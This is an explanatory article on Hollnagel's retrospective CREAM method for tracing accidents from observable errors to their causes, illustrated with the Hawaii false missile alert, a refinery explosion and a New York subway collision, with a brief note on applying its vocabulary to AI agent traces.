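# Retrospective CREAM: tracing accidents from observable errors to their causes, and whether the method suits AI agent failures

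## How errors were classified before 1998, and the separation of appearance from cause

The Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM) is a way to analyse how human actions contribute to accidents. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist and safety researcher, published it as a book in 1998. Analysts can run it forwards, to estimate how likely people are to fail at a planned task, or backwards, to trace an accident to the conditions behind it. In the backward form, retrospective CREAM, analysts start with what visibly went wrong and follow linked tables to causes in people, technology and organisations. This form relies on a distinction Hollnagel had drawn some years earlier between the outward form of a wrong action and the reasons for it. Most schemes in use before then had mixed the two.

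### A false alarm, described twice

On the morning of 13 January 2018, phones, televisions and radios across Hawaii carried a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The same day, Governor David Ige told a press conference that an "employee pushed the wrong button" during a shift change at the emergency management agency. News outlets reported the cause as human error, as in Fortune's *Hawaii Missile Alert Was Caused by Human Error, Officials Say* (2018).

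At the end of the month, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks in the United States, gave a longer account. Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, an address to the commissioners, traced the alert to a drill. The midnight shift supervisor had decided to run an unannounced missile exercise at the change of shift because it was a hard time to respond well. The incoming supervisor mistakenly thought the exercise was for the departing officers, so he was not there to oversee the arriving ones. At 8:05 the midnight supervisor telephoned the watch centre, posing as the US Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but, contrary to the agency's script, also included the sentence "this is not a drill". According to a written statement, one of the three officers who heard the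 recording caught that sentence, missed the word "exercise" and believed the threat was real. That officer chose the live alert from a menu that also listed the test alerts, then clicked "yes" at a prompt that was worded the same for both. No rule required a colleague to approve the alert.

The two accounts lead to different repairs, so the way an error is classified affects which remedies people try. If somebody pushed the wrong button, the agency might retrain or dismiss that person, or redesign the menu. None of these would help if the officer sincerely believed that a missile was coming. McGinnis (2018) pointed out in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, testimony to a US Senate committee, that only one officer was mistaken, so requiring a second officer's approval would have stopped the alert. The agency has since required two people to validate every alert and test.

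Ige's version was also wrong on the facts. MPR News (2018) reported the FCC's preliminary finding that the worker had not chosen the alert by accident. Wiley was more careful, noting that the officer had refused an interview and that investigators could not yet judge whether the claim of a sincere belief was true. By the final report that April they had accepted it, according to the Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. Every version describes the same visible act, a live alert sent during a drill that called for a test message. Everyone knew the form of the error within minutes, but its cause remained unresolved for almost three months.

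### Omission and commission

Human reliability analysis, the field to which CREAM belongs, developed within engineering risk assessment, chiefly for nuclear power plants. To find the probability of a serious accident, engineers draw an event tree. It begins with a fault, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each point where a safeguard either works or fails. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path. Suppose the pipe bursts once in a thousand years of operation, the automatic pump then fails one time in a hundred, and the operators, who have twenty minutes to open a valve by hand, fail one time in fifty. The path on which both safeguards fail then occurs once in five million years. Specialists in human reliability supply figures like the one in fifty by identifying the actions on which safety depends and estimating how often people will fail at them.

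An event tree allows only success or failure at each branch, and the oldest division of human errors similarly has two categories. An error of omission is the absence of a required action, while an error of commission is an action that somebody performs wrongly or that nobody required. Hollnagel (2000), in *Looking for errors of omission and commission*, calls the pair an artefact of the event tree and raises four objections to it. The pair does not separate the manifestation of an error from its cause, and it refers to classes of incorrect action rather than particular instances. It also provides no unique way to classify an event, and the errors left over after the omissions are too diverse to make a single category.

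Two examples illustrate the objection about uniqueness, because each can be classified as both an omission and a commission. If the operators open the valve after an hour, they have committed an omission at the twenty-minute branch of the tree, but the plant's log shows an action at the wrong time, which is a commission. In the Hawaii alert, the officer omitted the test message and sent a live one instead.

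### Reason's slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Psychologists were more interested in what had happened in the person, or between the person and the machine. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a history of research on human error, recounts an example from 1942. Alphonse Chapanis, the first psychologist at the US Army Air Force's medical laboratory, examined the B-17 bomber, which had an unusually high number of crash landings. He found that busy pilots were retracting the landing gear instead of the flaps. The switches for the two were identical, sat together and were used in sequence. Chapanis fixed a small rubber wheel to one lever and a wedge to the other. After this and related work on cockpit design, the supposed pilot errors almost disappeared. By 1962 psychologists were sorting errors by stage of mental processing. Payne and Altman, whom Read and colleagues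 credit with one of the first such schemes, distinguished errors of input (perceiving), mediation (thinking) and output (acting).

In 1990, the British psychologist James Reason set out the best-known scheme, which classifies errors by the person's intentions. Reason (2008) explains in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* that the analyst asks whether the person meant to act at all, then whether the actions went as planned, and then whether the plan achieved its goal. If the actions departed from the plan, the error is a slip (a failure of execution) or a lapse (a failure of memory). If they followed the plan but the plan was inadequate, the error is a mistake. A mistake is rule-based when somebody misapplies a good rule, applies a bad one or neglects a good one. It is knowledge-based when the situation is new and no ready rule exists. Violations are deliberate departures from a rule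 or procedure, and Reason notes that a failure to follow a standard procedure can be both an error and a violation.

All of these categories depend on what was in a person's mind, yet analysts often assign them based on what the person did. Reason gives the medical example of a nurse who gives a dose late, which he calls a lapse. The lateness is on record, but the analyst has to infer that the nurse forgot. The nurse may instead have been busy with an emergency, misread the chart, or waited for a pharmacy that was running late. Reason also describes a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 as making a slip, but this is true only if the physician intended to write 0.5. If the physician believed that 5 was the right dose, the same prescription would be a mistake rather than a slip.

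Even a full account of what a person thought may not settle the category. Judged by intention, the Hawaii officer made a mistake, because the action went as planned but the plan was wrong for a drill. But Reason also counts misidentifying messages and signals as a failure of recognition, which he classifies under slips and lapses. Bolton (2017), in *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior*, also finds the boundaries between Reason's varieties of slip fuzzy and attributes this to Reason's informal definitions.

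Reason recognized that errors with the same outward form can have different causes. An omission, he writes, can begin at any of four stages: a person may leave the action out of the plan, forget the intention, skip the step during execution, or fail to notice its absence when checking progress. He considered this a weakness of lists based on outward form, which reveal little about the underlying process, but Hollnagel drew a different conclusion.

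### Hollnagel's phenotypes

In "The phenotype of erroneous actions" (1993), Hollnagel borrowed two terms from genetics. The phenotype of an erroneous action is how it observably departs from a plan, and the genotype is whatever produced the departure. Hollnagel chose the phrase "erroneous action" carefully, having asked at a NATO conference a decade earlier whether human error existed as a phenomenon at all.

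The paper builds its list of forms upwards from single actions. An observer can detect a simple, or zero-order, phenotype by comparing one action with the plan. Bolton lists nine of them:

| Simple phenotype | What an observer sees |
|---|---|
| Premature start | The action begins too early |
| Delayed start | The action begins too late |
| Premature finish | The action ends too soon |
| Delayed completion | The action ends too late |
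| Omission | The action does not occur |
| Jump forward | An action from later in the plan occurs now |
| Jump backward | An earlier action occurs again |
| Repetition | The action just completed occurs again |
| Intrusion | An action from outside the plan occurs |

Complex, or first-order, phenotypes are combinations of simple ones, and an observer must see several actions to recognise them. Suppose someone performs a four-step procedure in the order 1, 3, 2, 4. After the second action, the observer has seen only a jump forward. When step 2 follows, the pattern becomes a reversal of two neighbouring steps. If the person had instead gone from step 3 to step 4 and stopped, the observer would have recorded an omission. Other complex phenotypes include time compression (several actions start or finish too early), side-tracking (one part of a plan replaces another) and recovery (the person goes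 back and performs steps missed earlier). Hollnagel allowed for a second order of combinations but did not specify its members. The 1998 method replaced this list with eight groups of error modes, its term for phenotypes.

Recording an error's form before its cause has several advantages. People with different theories of the mind can agree that an action came late. The record also stays valid if the explanation changes, as it would have in Hawaii between January and April. And a computer can do much of the classification if it has a plan and a log of actions. Bolton reports that engineers have mostly used the phenotypes to detect errors during operation and to generate simulated errors when testing a design, while designers have used Reason's types to understand what causes errors and remove the conditions for them. The phenotype does not explain an error, but it gives investigators a fixed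 place to start looking for an explanation. In the same period, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, also insisted that finding an erroneous action should start an investigation, not end it, and they described attributing error as more a social and psychological process than a technical one.

The separation of appearance from cause is not complete. A phenotype is a departure from a plan, so identifying one requires deciding which plan applied. The Hawaii alert was an intrusion if the plan was the drill, but it was correct under the procedure for a real attack, which the officer believed to be in force. The names of some complex forms also imply a cause. "Place losing" means performing planned actions in an arbitrary order, but a person can do that without having lost their place. "Capture" means that part of another routine appears in the wrong position, which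 an observer can recognise only by knowing the person's other routines.

### Where the genetic analogy holds and where it is loose

The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the terms "genotype" and "phenotype" in a 1909 book that drew on experiments with beans. Dietrich and DiMarco (2026) explain in *The Genotype/Phenotype Distinction* that his phenotype was at first a statistical idea, the centre around which a measured trait such as bean length varies. A mixed population of beans could show one smooth distribution of lengths but contain five purebred lines with different genes. Biologists now treat the relation as many-to-many, since one genotype can correspond to different phenotypes and different genotypes to the same phenotype. Hollnagel's analogy depends on this many-to-many relation, which also holds between causes and errors. Distraction may lead to an omission one day and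 a repetition the next, and an omission may come from distraction, a missing page in a manual or a broken switch.

In other respects the comparison is weak. The "genotype" of an erroneous action may be a badly worded recording that somebody played once, which is neither inherited nor passed on. Hollnagel's genotypes also include the environment, such as equipment and management, which biologists treat as separate from the genotype. They can cause one another, as genes do not, when careless preparation leads to a faulty recording and the recording leads to a misheard message. The idea that a genotype has to be inferred fits only some of these causes. A lapse of attention leaves no direct record, but an investigator can play back a recording or inspect a confirmation prompt. "Genotype" here therefore means only a contributing cause, usually an inferred one, that belongs to a person, a technology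 or an organisation. Baxter (2000), in *State Misinterpretation in Flight Crew Behaviour*, suggests reading "organisation" broadly, as the whole environment of the work.

### Terms for causes and labels

In CREAM, a consequent is an effect, and an antecedent is a factor that may have produced it. The terms describe positions in a causal chain, so the same thing can be both. In Hawaii, the officer's false belief was the consequent of the misheard recording and the antecedent of the live alert. Older lists that put "poor decision" among the errors and "poor decision-making" among the causes of error had no way to distinguish these positions.

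A flat label is a category attached to an incident without stating how it connects to the others. The FCC's summary of the Hawaii case, human error combined with inadequate safeguards, consists of two flat labels, although the narrative behind it describes a chain of connected events. Busse (2002), in *Cognitive Error Analysis in Accident and Incident Investigation in Safety-Critical Domains*, observes that error categories mostly convey the "what" and the "how" of an accident, not the "why". She adds that analysts usually weigh several explanations before choosing a category, then leave that reasoning out of the record.

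Two more of Hollnagel's ideas are background to the method. The first is a short list of performance conditions, which are features of the work situation, such as the available time and the quality of training, that an analyst rates for the situation as a whole. The second is his Contextual Control Model, which describes how much people control their next action, from almost random choice in a panic to planning well ahead.

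The same vocabulary may suit failures without a human operator. An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a file editor, and acting on the results. Its trace is the ordered record of inputs, outputs, tool calls and results. If an agent deletes the wrong file, the deletion is in the trace, and "misuse of a tool" is a flat label for it.

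### Measuring agreement between analysts

A classification is of little use if two analysts who read the same report choose different categories. The simplest measure of inter-coder agreement is the percentage of cases to which both give the same code. It flatters any scheme in which one code is very common, because analysts who choose without reading will often coincide. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now known as Cohen's kappa:

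kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two analysts always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. Suppose two analysts read 100 accident reports and decide for each whether inattention played a part. Each answers "yes" 90 times. Both answer "yes" for 82 reports and "no" for 2, so they agree on 84%. By chance, both would answer "yes" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and "no" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, for a total of 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. If each analyst instead answered "yes" 50 times and they still agreed on 84 reports, chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.68.

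## The 1998 classification scheme: error modes, groups of causes and links

Hollnagel's 1998 scheme consists of a set of error modes, fourteen groups of causes, and the links between them. Each group has one table that defines its entries and another that lists the factors that may have produced each entry, called its antecedents. An analyst picks the error mode that fits the visible action, looks up its possible antecedents, and then looks up the antecedents of those.

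### Error modes

Hollnagel sorted wrong actions into eight groups. *Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM)*, an online summary of the method, arranges them under four broader headings, and Baxter lists their specific forms:

| Heading | Error mode | Specific forms |
|---|---|---|
| Action at the wrong time | Timing | Too early, too late, omitted |
| | Duration | Too long, too short |
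| Action of the wrong type | Force | Too much, too little |
| | Distance | Too far, too short |
| | Speed | Too fast, too slow |
| | Direction | Wrong direction, wrong kind of movement (such as pulling instead of turning) |
| Action at the wrong object | Object | A neighbouring, similar or unrelated object |
| Action in the wrong place | Sequence | Omission, skip forward, skip backward, repetition, reversal, wrong action |

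"Place" means a position in a sequence of actions, not a physical location. Most of the nine simple phenotypes in Hollnagel's 1993 list reappear under timing, duration and sequence. Reversal, previously a complex phenotype, is now a form of sequence. The groups for force, distance, speed, direction and object are new. They describe how a person physically operates a control such as a lever or a valve, which the 1993 list had no terms for because it emphasised time and order.

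The new list removes part of the old difficulty with omissions. One analyst may still call the valve opened after an hour a late action and another an omitted one, but both are now forms of timing. Hollnagel attached the links to the group, not to the specific form, so both analysts continue with the same list of possible causes. However, omission also appears under sequence, and the definitions Baxter used to code aviation incidents separate the two uses only slightly. The timing form is an action not performed in the time allowed, and the sequence form is an action not carried out, "especially the last action". A pilot's failure to complete the final item on a checklist fits both definitions.

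The Hawaii alert is also hard to classify because it fits two error modes. The live alert shared a menu with the test alerts, so the action was on a neighbouring or similar object, which is the "wrong object" mode. It was also a wrong action in the drill's sequence, which is the "sequence" mode. In Baxter's aviation version of the tables, the specific antecedents for wrong object are ambiguous and incorrect labels, which would lead an analyst to examine the menu. The specific antecedents for sequence include neither.

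Published descriptions of the scheme also differ in some details. The online summary lists the forms of the error mode "sequence" as reversal, repetition, commission and intrusion, which brings back "commission", a category Hollnagel had criticised as too broad to be useful. Two teams working from different summaries could therefore code the same event differently.

### Causes in the person, the technology and the organisation

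Hollnagel divided the genotypes into three families, covering people, technology and organisation, which he derived from a model of how people operate machines. In 1976 the psychologist Ulric Neisser described perception as a cycle. In Baxter's summary, the operator of a complex system acts on an idea of the system, the action changes the system, and the operator notices the change and revises the idea. To explain how well somebody performed, a researcher therefore has to study the person, the interaction and the system. Hollnagel widened these three subjects into his three families.

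Moura, Beer and colleagues, in *Learning from major accidents to improve system design*, list the general causes in each group:

| Family | Group | General causes |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Observation | Observation missed, false observation, wrong identification |
| | Interpretation | Faulty diagnosis, wrong reasoning, decision error, delayed interpretation, incorrect prediction |
| | Planning | Inadequate plan, priority error |
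| | Temporary factors | Memory failure, fear, distraction, fatigue, performance variability, inattention, physiological stress, psychological stress |
| | Permanent factors | Functional impairment, cognitive style, cognitive bias |
| Technology | Equipment | Equipment failure, software fault |
| | Procedures | Inadequate procedure |
| | Temporary interface problems | Access limitations, ambiguous information, incomplete information |
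| | Permanent interface problems | Access problems, mislabelling |
| Organisation | Communication | Communication failure, missing information |
| | Organisation | Maintenance failure, inadequate quality control, management problem, design failure, inadequate task allocation, social pressure |
| | Training | Insufficient skills, insufficient knowledge |
| | Ambient conditions | Temperature, sound, humidity, illumination, other, adverse ambient condition |
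| | Working conditions | Excessive demand, poor workplace layout, inadequate team support, irregular working hours |

Performance variability means that a person's actions become less precise. Cognitive style is how a person habitually searches for information, such as checking several sources together or one after another. Cognitive bias includes looking only for data that confirm an assumption, and believing that one's actions control a system when they do not. One interface group covers temporary problems, such as glare that hides a display for an hour, and the other covers permanent problems, such as two switches that a designer placed too close together.

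Hollnagel divided the cognitive functions into analysis, which covers observation and interpretation, and synthesis, which covers planning and execution. The person family has a group for each of these functions except execution. *Human reliability assessment method applied to investigate human factors in NDT* (Larouzee, Martin and Calmon, 2023), a study of inspectors who read X-ray films of welds in nuclear plants, explains that execution has no group of its own because the error modes already describe failures of execution.

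A refinery explosion that Moura and colleagues coded shows how causes from all three families can contribute to one wrong action. Before workers removed a pump for repair, an operator tried to close the valve that isolated it. The operator turned the valve wrench until it lay across the pipe, which by convention means closed. But someone had fitted the wrench's square collar in an unusual position, so the valve was open. Gasoline components escaped and exploded, injuring six people. The error mode was a movement in the wrong direction.

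Moura and colleagues recorded five causes in the person family. The first was a missed observation, because the operators overlooked an indicator on the valve that correctly showed "open". The second was a wrong identification by a mechanic who double-checked the valve and judged from the wrench that it was closed. The others were wrong reasoning from the position of the wrench, a cognitive bias towards evidence that confirmed the first impression, and a priority error, because the operator later noticed the indicator but went to fetch tools anyway. In the technology family, the wrench and the indicator together gave ambiguous information. In the organisation family, a design failure allowed the collar to fit in any position, and inadequate quality control left the misfitted collar in place. Moura and colleagues connect several of these causes in a chain, in which the design failure produced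 the ambiguous information, which made the operator's reasoning plausible. An analyst who used only the person family would have found no reason to change the collar.

### General and specific entries

The observation group shows how the tables work. Baxter reproduces the table that defines its consequents:

| General consequent | Specific consequent | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Observation missed | Overlook cue or signal | A person misses a signal or event that should have started an action |
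| | Overlook measurement | A person misses information or an event, usually during a series of actions |
| False observation | False reaction | A person responds to an incorrect stimulus |
| | False recognition | A person recognises an event incorrectly or mistakes it for something else |
| Wrong identification | Mistaken cue | A person mistakes a signal for something else |
| | Partial identification | A person identifies an event incompletely |
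| | Incorrect identification | A person identifies an event incorrectly |

The specific consequents add detail to the general one but do not affect what comes next, because Hollnagel linked only the general consequents to antecedents. An operator who overlooks an alarm and an operator who overlooks a temperature reading therefore share one list of possible causes. These are the links for the group:

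| General consequent | General antecedents | Specific antecedents |
|---|---|---|
| Observation missed | Equipment failure, faulty diagnosis, inadequate plan, functional impairment, inattention | Information overload, multiple signals, noise, parallax |
| False observation | Fatigue, distraction | None defined |
| Wrong identification | Distraction, missing information, faulty diagnosis, mislabelling | Ambiguous symbol set, ambiguous signals, erroneous information, habit or expectancy, information overload |

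An antecedent's type, "general" or "specific", also determines whether the search can continue. Every general antecedent is itself a consequent in another table. An analyst who concludes that an operator missed a signal because of inattention next looks up inattention in the table of temporary personal factors. A specific antecedent has no row of its own, so the branch ends there. For example, parallax, the misreading of a needle on a dial because the reader looks at it from an angle, is a specific antecedent, and the scheme has no link from it to the person who mounted the dial too high.

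The choice of a general consequent therefore has large effects, and the definitions do not always make clear which one to choose. "False recognition" and "mistaken cue" both mean mistaking something for something else. The first belongs to false observation, whose only antecedents are fatigue and distraction, while the second belongs to wrong identification, whose antecedents include bad labels and erroneous information. The choice between them therefore determines whether the analyst goes on to study the operator's hours of sleep or the control panel. Baxter found the names of the specific consequents difficult to tell apart and built coding software that displays the definitions instead, which helps only where the definitions differ.

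In the Hawaii case, an analyst could choose any of the three rows. The officer did not hear the word "exercise" (observation missed), mistook a practice message for a real one (false observation), and understood only part of the recording (wrong identification). Only the wrong identification row lists antecedents that directly describe the contradictory recording: ambiguous signals, erroneous information and missing information.

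Hollnagel provided some help for an analyst who has started in the wrong row. Baxter explains that antecedents in the same row as a consequent are direct, while those in other rows of the same table are indirect. Missing information is thus an indirect antecedent of a missed observation. Analysts consider the direct antecedents first, because these are assumed to be more closely related to the consequent, and can then look at the indirect ones. Including the indirect antecedents means the choice of row matters less, but it also widens the search, from five general antecedents to nine for a missed observation.

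### Why the tables form a network

The groups are arranged as a hierarchy, with observation under analysis, analysis under the cognitive functions, and these under the person. This arrangement helps an analyst find a table, but it doesn't determine which causes can produce which effects. The causal links don't form a hierarchy, because an effect can have more than one cause. In the observation table, faulty diagnosis and distraction can each lead to a wrong identification. Faulty diagnosis can also lead to a missed observation, and distraction to a false observation. The links also cross between families, as when equipment failure leads to a missed observation.

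The links can also run against the order in which textbooks usually present mental processes. Hollnagel's table allows a bad observation to cause a bad diagnosis, as a reader would expect from treating Payne and Altman's input, mediation and output as successive stages, but it also lists faulty diagnosis and inadequate plan as antecedents of a missed observation. An operator who has already decided that a pump is broken will watch the pump and may not see that a tank is running empty. Missing that reading leaves the wrong diagnosis in place, so the operator keeps watching the pump.

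This follows from the Contextual Control Model, Hollnagel's account of cognition in CREAM, in which performance depends on competence (the skills, knowledge and mental functions a person can draw on) and control (how the person chooses among them in a given situation). The online summary lists four modes of control: scrambled, opportunistic, tactical and strategic. A person with strategic control may observe, interpret, plan and act in that order, while a person with scrambled control may act first and interpret the result afterwards. Baxter notes that the model does not treat cognition as a fixed sequence of steps. If the links in a classification imposed such a sequence, analysts would have to describe a panicking operator as having followed those steps in order.

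Hollnagel's network removes the assumption about the order of the stages but keeps the stages themselves. Observation, interpretation and planning are still separate groups, and an analyst still has to decide which of them failed by inferring what happened in somebody's mind. In the Hawaii case, for example, nobody can observe whether the officer misheard the recording or heard it correctly and misunderstood it.

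A network is also harder to use than a hierarchy. Hollnagel writes in *CREAM*, an introduction from around 2002, that keeping track of an analysis was a practical problem from the beginning. He says the problem was worse because the method is recursive (analysts repeat the same step on each result) and because the classification is not hierarchical. He and others wrote hypertext versions that let analysts click from one table to the next. Serwy (2007), who built a later tool of this kind at the University of Illinois, calls the method "quite powerful, but cumbersome to do by hand".

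### What justifies a link

The scheme restricts which causes an analyst can link. Its tables contain 49 general causes, so each of the three observation failures could in principle follow from any of the other 48, which makes 144 possible links. Hollnagel's table permits 11 of these directly, or about 8%. The scheme is more than a list of labels only if these 11 links are the right ones.

According to Baxter, Hollnagel decided which links to allow on both theoretical and practical grounds. The theoretical grounds come from research on cognition, which gives reasons to expect that a tired person will see things that are not there. The practical grounds come from several years of research in process industries, particularly nuclear power. The links therefore describe what can happen in general and are not evidence about any particular accident. The table allows an analyst to consider fatigue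 as the cause of a false observation, but to record it as a cause, the analyst also needs evidence from the case, such as a duty roster showing that the operator had been awake for twenty hours.

The links also have no weights. In the backward version of CREAM, equipment failure and functional impairment are in the same row, with nothing to indicate which more often leads to a missed observation. In the forward version, Hollnagel gave nominal probabilities to thirteen types of failure. Larouzee and colleagues reproduce his value for an action on the wrong object, which is 0.0005. Baxter points out that Hollnagel intended the relation between antecedent and consequent to be slightly weaker than causation.

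Eight of the 11 direct links from the observation group lead to other entries in the person family, two lead to technology (equipment failure and mislabelling), and one leads to the organisation (missing information). None leads to training, although people often miss a signal because nobody taught them to look for it. An analyst can reach training only indirectly, for example through an inadequate plan. The three families are nearly balanced in the list of causes, with 21 entries for the person and 20 for the organisation, but the first step back from a missed signal usually leads to another fact about the person who missed it. Whether an analysis reaches the organisation therefore depends on how long the analyst continues.

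Larouzee and colleagues note that Hollnagel allowed analysts to alter the categories to suit their field, and road traffic researchers later did so extensively. Baxter went further and let analysts add a new link whenever an incident report described a connection that the tables lacked. This avoids forcing an unusual incident into an unsuitable category, and Baxter expected it to make every report in the aviation database codable. But the incident that prompted a new link cannot also test it, so analysts would need to check whether the link recurs in other incidents.

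### Gaps in the tables

Hollnagel marked many cells "None defined". The table below counts the general causes that have no specific antecedent in Baxter's version. It excludes the four general causes that are not in the list by Moura and colleagues. Baxter added specific antecedents for aviation, so the 1998 original may have more gaps than the table shows.

| Family | General causes | Without a specific antecedent |
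|---|---|---|
| Person | 21 | 6 |
| Technology | 8 | 3 |
| Organisation | 20 | 16 |

If the cell for specific antecedents is empty, an analyst may still be able to continue the search through the general antecedents in the same row, but can't describe the cause as precisely. In Baxter's tables, for example, an analyst can attribute a distraction to the boss, a telephone, a commotion or a competing task, but has no specific antecedents to choose from for a management problem, a design failure or insufficient knowledge. For some consequents the tables list no antecedents of either kind, so the branch ends there even if the investigators know more about the cause.

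Some specific antecedents also duplicate general causes elsewhere. Noise is a specific antecedent of a missed observation, and sound is a general cause under ambient conditions. Inadequate training is a specific antecedent of an inadequate plan, although training also has its own group. An analyst who picks the specific antecedent stops there, even where the general cause would have allowed the search to continue. This duplication may be one reason some entries go unused. Moura and colleagues coded 238 major accidents and never recorded sound, humidity or cognitive style.

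Hollnagel meant the scheme to be generic, but Baxter found that it still showed its origins in the process industries. The specific antecedents of equipment failure include fire, flooding, power failure, tremor and the impact of a projectile, all hazards that engineers consider when designing a nuclear plant. To code incidents in cockpits, Baxter had to add autopilots that failed to hold an altitude and radio calls that interrupted a checklist. The scheme has a single entry for software, and its definitions in Baxter's tables cover systems that run slowly, transmit late, become unstable or fail to supply information, but not a program that runs normally and gives a wrong answer.

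Correct actions fit awkwardly into the scheme because every table describes something that went wrong. Hollnagel suggested a category called "no erroneous action", either within each group or as a separate group, but Baxter considers the suggestion almost an afterthought. A correct action can come before or after anything, so to include it, Hollnagel would have had to make it an antecedent of every consequent in the tables and make every other entry an antecedent of it. The links would then no longer narrow the search. Baxter says analysts can either treat correct actions as indirect antecedents or leave them out. Leaving them out turns the remaining links into stronger causal claims than Hollnagel intended, but Baxter sees no harm in it unless a study counts the actions that come between two events.

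The scheme works less well, however, when a correct action helps to cause an accident. In the refinery, the mechanic who double-checked the valve locked and tagged it so that nobody could move it, exactly as the safety procedure required. The code for wrong identification covers the mechanic's mistaken belief that the valve was closed, but the scheme has no code for the locking, which secured the valve in the open position.

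## The 1998 procedure for tracing an accident back to its causes

An analyst who followed every antecedent in Hollnagel's tables would soon have too many paths to check. If each entry had five possible causes, tracing four steps back from one error mode would give 625 paths (5⁴). The retrospective procedure therefore narrows the search in three ways before the analyst works through the tables in detail.

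### Narrowing the search

The analyst first describes the context of the accident, using the performance conditions. Baxter lists eight: the adequacy of the organisation, the working conditions, the interface and other operational support, the availability of procedures and plans, the number of simultaneous goals, the available time, the adequacy of training and experience, and the quality of crew collaboration. Hollnagel's 1998 list has a ninth, the time of day. The conditions affect one another, and Hollnagel specified the direction of these effects. Better crew collaboration, for example, leaves more time for the task, so an analyst who finds that a crew was short of time should also ask how well its members worked together.

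Next, the analyst excludes error modes that can't occur in the task and leaves unlikely ones for later. A subway driver can't steer, for instance, so the analyst would exclude steering the wrong way but not braking too late. Finally, the analyst compares the performance conditions with the three families of causes to decide which tables to consult first. If the equipment worked well and the crew had been awake all night, the analyst would naturally start with the person and organisation families.

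All three steps rely on an early impression of the accident, which may be wrong. They also need a well-documented case. Baxter notes that an official accident report is typically hundreds of pages long, while a pilot's voluntary report of an incident may be a single sentence with almost no context. He adds that analysts use the performance conditions more to predict errors than to explain past ones.

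### The detailed search

Baxter condenses the rest of the procedure into four steps. With the requirement for evidence written in, the search runs as follows:

1. Choose an error mode that fits the observed action, and treat it as the current consequent.
2. Look up the current consequent and list its general and specific antecedents.
3. Keep each antecedent that the evidence from the accident supports.
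4. If a supported antecedent is specific, record it and end that branch.
5. If a supported antecedent is general, record it, make it the current consequent and return to step 2.
6. If the evidence supports no antecedent, end the branch.
7. When no branch remains open, start again with the next error mode, if there is one.

Steps 4 and 6 are the stop rules. A specific antecedent ends only its own branch. If the evidence shows that both noise and inattention contributed to a missed signal, the analyst records noise, ends that branch, and continues tracing the causes of inattention.

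Neither stop rule depends on how important a cause is. A branch may end because the tables go no further, or because nobody asked the witness who had the evidence. In *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods*, a survey for the Swedish nuclear regulator, Hollnagel and Speziali (2008) distinguish between accident analysis, which explains an event using the available data, and accident investigation, which also includes collecting the data. CREAM is a method of analysis in this sense, but they note that an organisation's regular method of analysis indirectly determines which data its investigators collect. For example, investigators who know the tables include irregular working hours are more likely to ask for the duty roster.

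In step 2, the analyst considers the direct antecedents before the indirect ones. All the error modes share one table of antecedents, so an analyst who has coded an action as "too far" can still consider the causes listed for "too fast", treating them as indirect antecedents.

The links can also lead the analyst back to an earlier entry, because a missed observation and a faulty diagnosis can each cause the other. Software that checks only whether each link is permitted will not detect this loop. The loop may describe something real, as with the operator who keeps watching the pump while a tank runs empty. But Baxter notes that a cause has to occur before its effect, so each pass around the loop must refer to an earlier moment with its own evidence. For example, an operator may have missed a reading at 10:05 because of a diagnosis made at 10:00, and made that diagnosis because of another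 reading missed at 9:50. If the record contains nothing relevant from before 9:50, the branch ends there.

### A tree of attributed causes

Because a consequent can keep several antecedents, the result is a causal tree. Baxter finds the common description of accidents as chains of events misleading because a chain has only one strand. Unlike an event tree, a causal tree can have more than two branches at any point. An accident with two error modes has two causal trees.

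The root of a causal tree is the error mode, the observable part of the accident, and the causes lie along the branches. The procedure has no step for choosing one of them as the "root cause" of the accident. Baxter calls them attributed causes, because an analyst has judged that they contributed. Hollnagel and Speziali similarly write that "finding the causes is a psychological rather than a logical process", but they say that an investigation should not depend on personal insight and that methods exist to limit subjective interpretation. CREAM only partly limits it, because its tables restrict the causes an analyst can name but the analyst still chooses among them.

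### The collision on the Williamsburg Bridge

One of Hollnagel's examples was a subway accident in New York. At about 6:12 a.m. on 5 June 1995, a train on the Williamsburg Bridge passed a red signal and hit the back of a stopped train. The collision killed the operator of the moving train, and hospitals treated more than sixty other people. These details come from *Safety Recommendation* (1996), a letter in which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported its conclusions to New York City Transit.

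The subway's signals divide the track into blocks. If a train passes a red signal, a trip arm beside the track applies the train's emergency brakes. The arm worked on the day of the accident, but the train did not stop in time.

The board's findings can be arranged under the nine performance conditions:

| Performance condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Organisation | Officials called the system safe when operators obeyed the rules, but seven accidents caused by operator error had killed five people in the previous five years |
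| Working conditions | Witnesses reported no loud noise or distracting activity |
| Interface and support | Another operator could see the signals and the trains ahead, and the trip arm worked |
| Procedures and plans | The rule for yellow signals set no speed, and the rule on radio calls confused operators |
| Simultaneous goals | No sign of competing tasks |
| Available time | About seven seconds between emergency braking and impact |
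| Time of day | Early morning, when people are sleepiest |
| Training and experience | The operator had 14 years' experience; a training video mentioned rest only briefly |
| Crew collaboration | The operator of the stopped train had not radioed the command centre |

These conditions suggest starting with the person and organisation families. The technology looks sound, since the signals were visible and the trip arm worked. But an analyst who set the technology family aside at this stage would have missed the board's most important finding, which concerned the signal system.

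#### Choosing the error mode

At least three error modes fit the accident: the train went too far (distance), it went too fast (speed), or its operator did not brake (timing, omitted). Hollnagel coded it as "distance, too far" rather than "speed, too fast".

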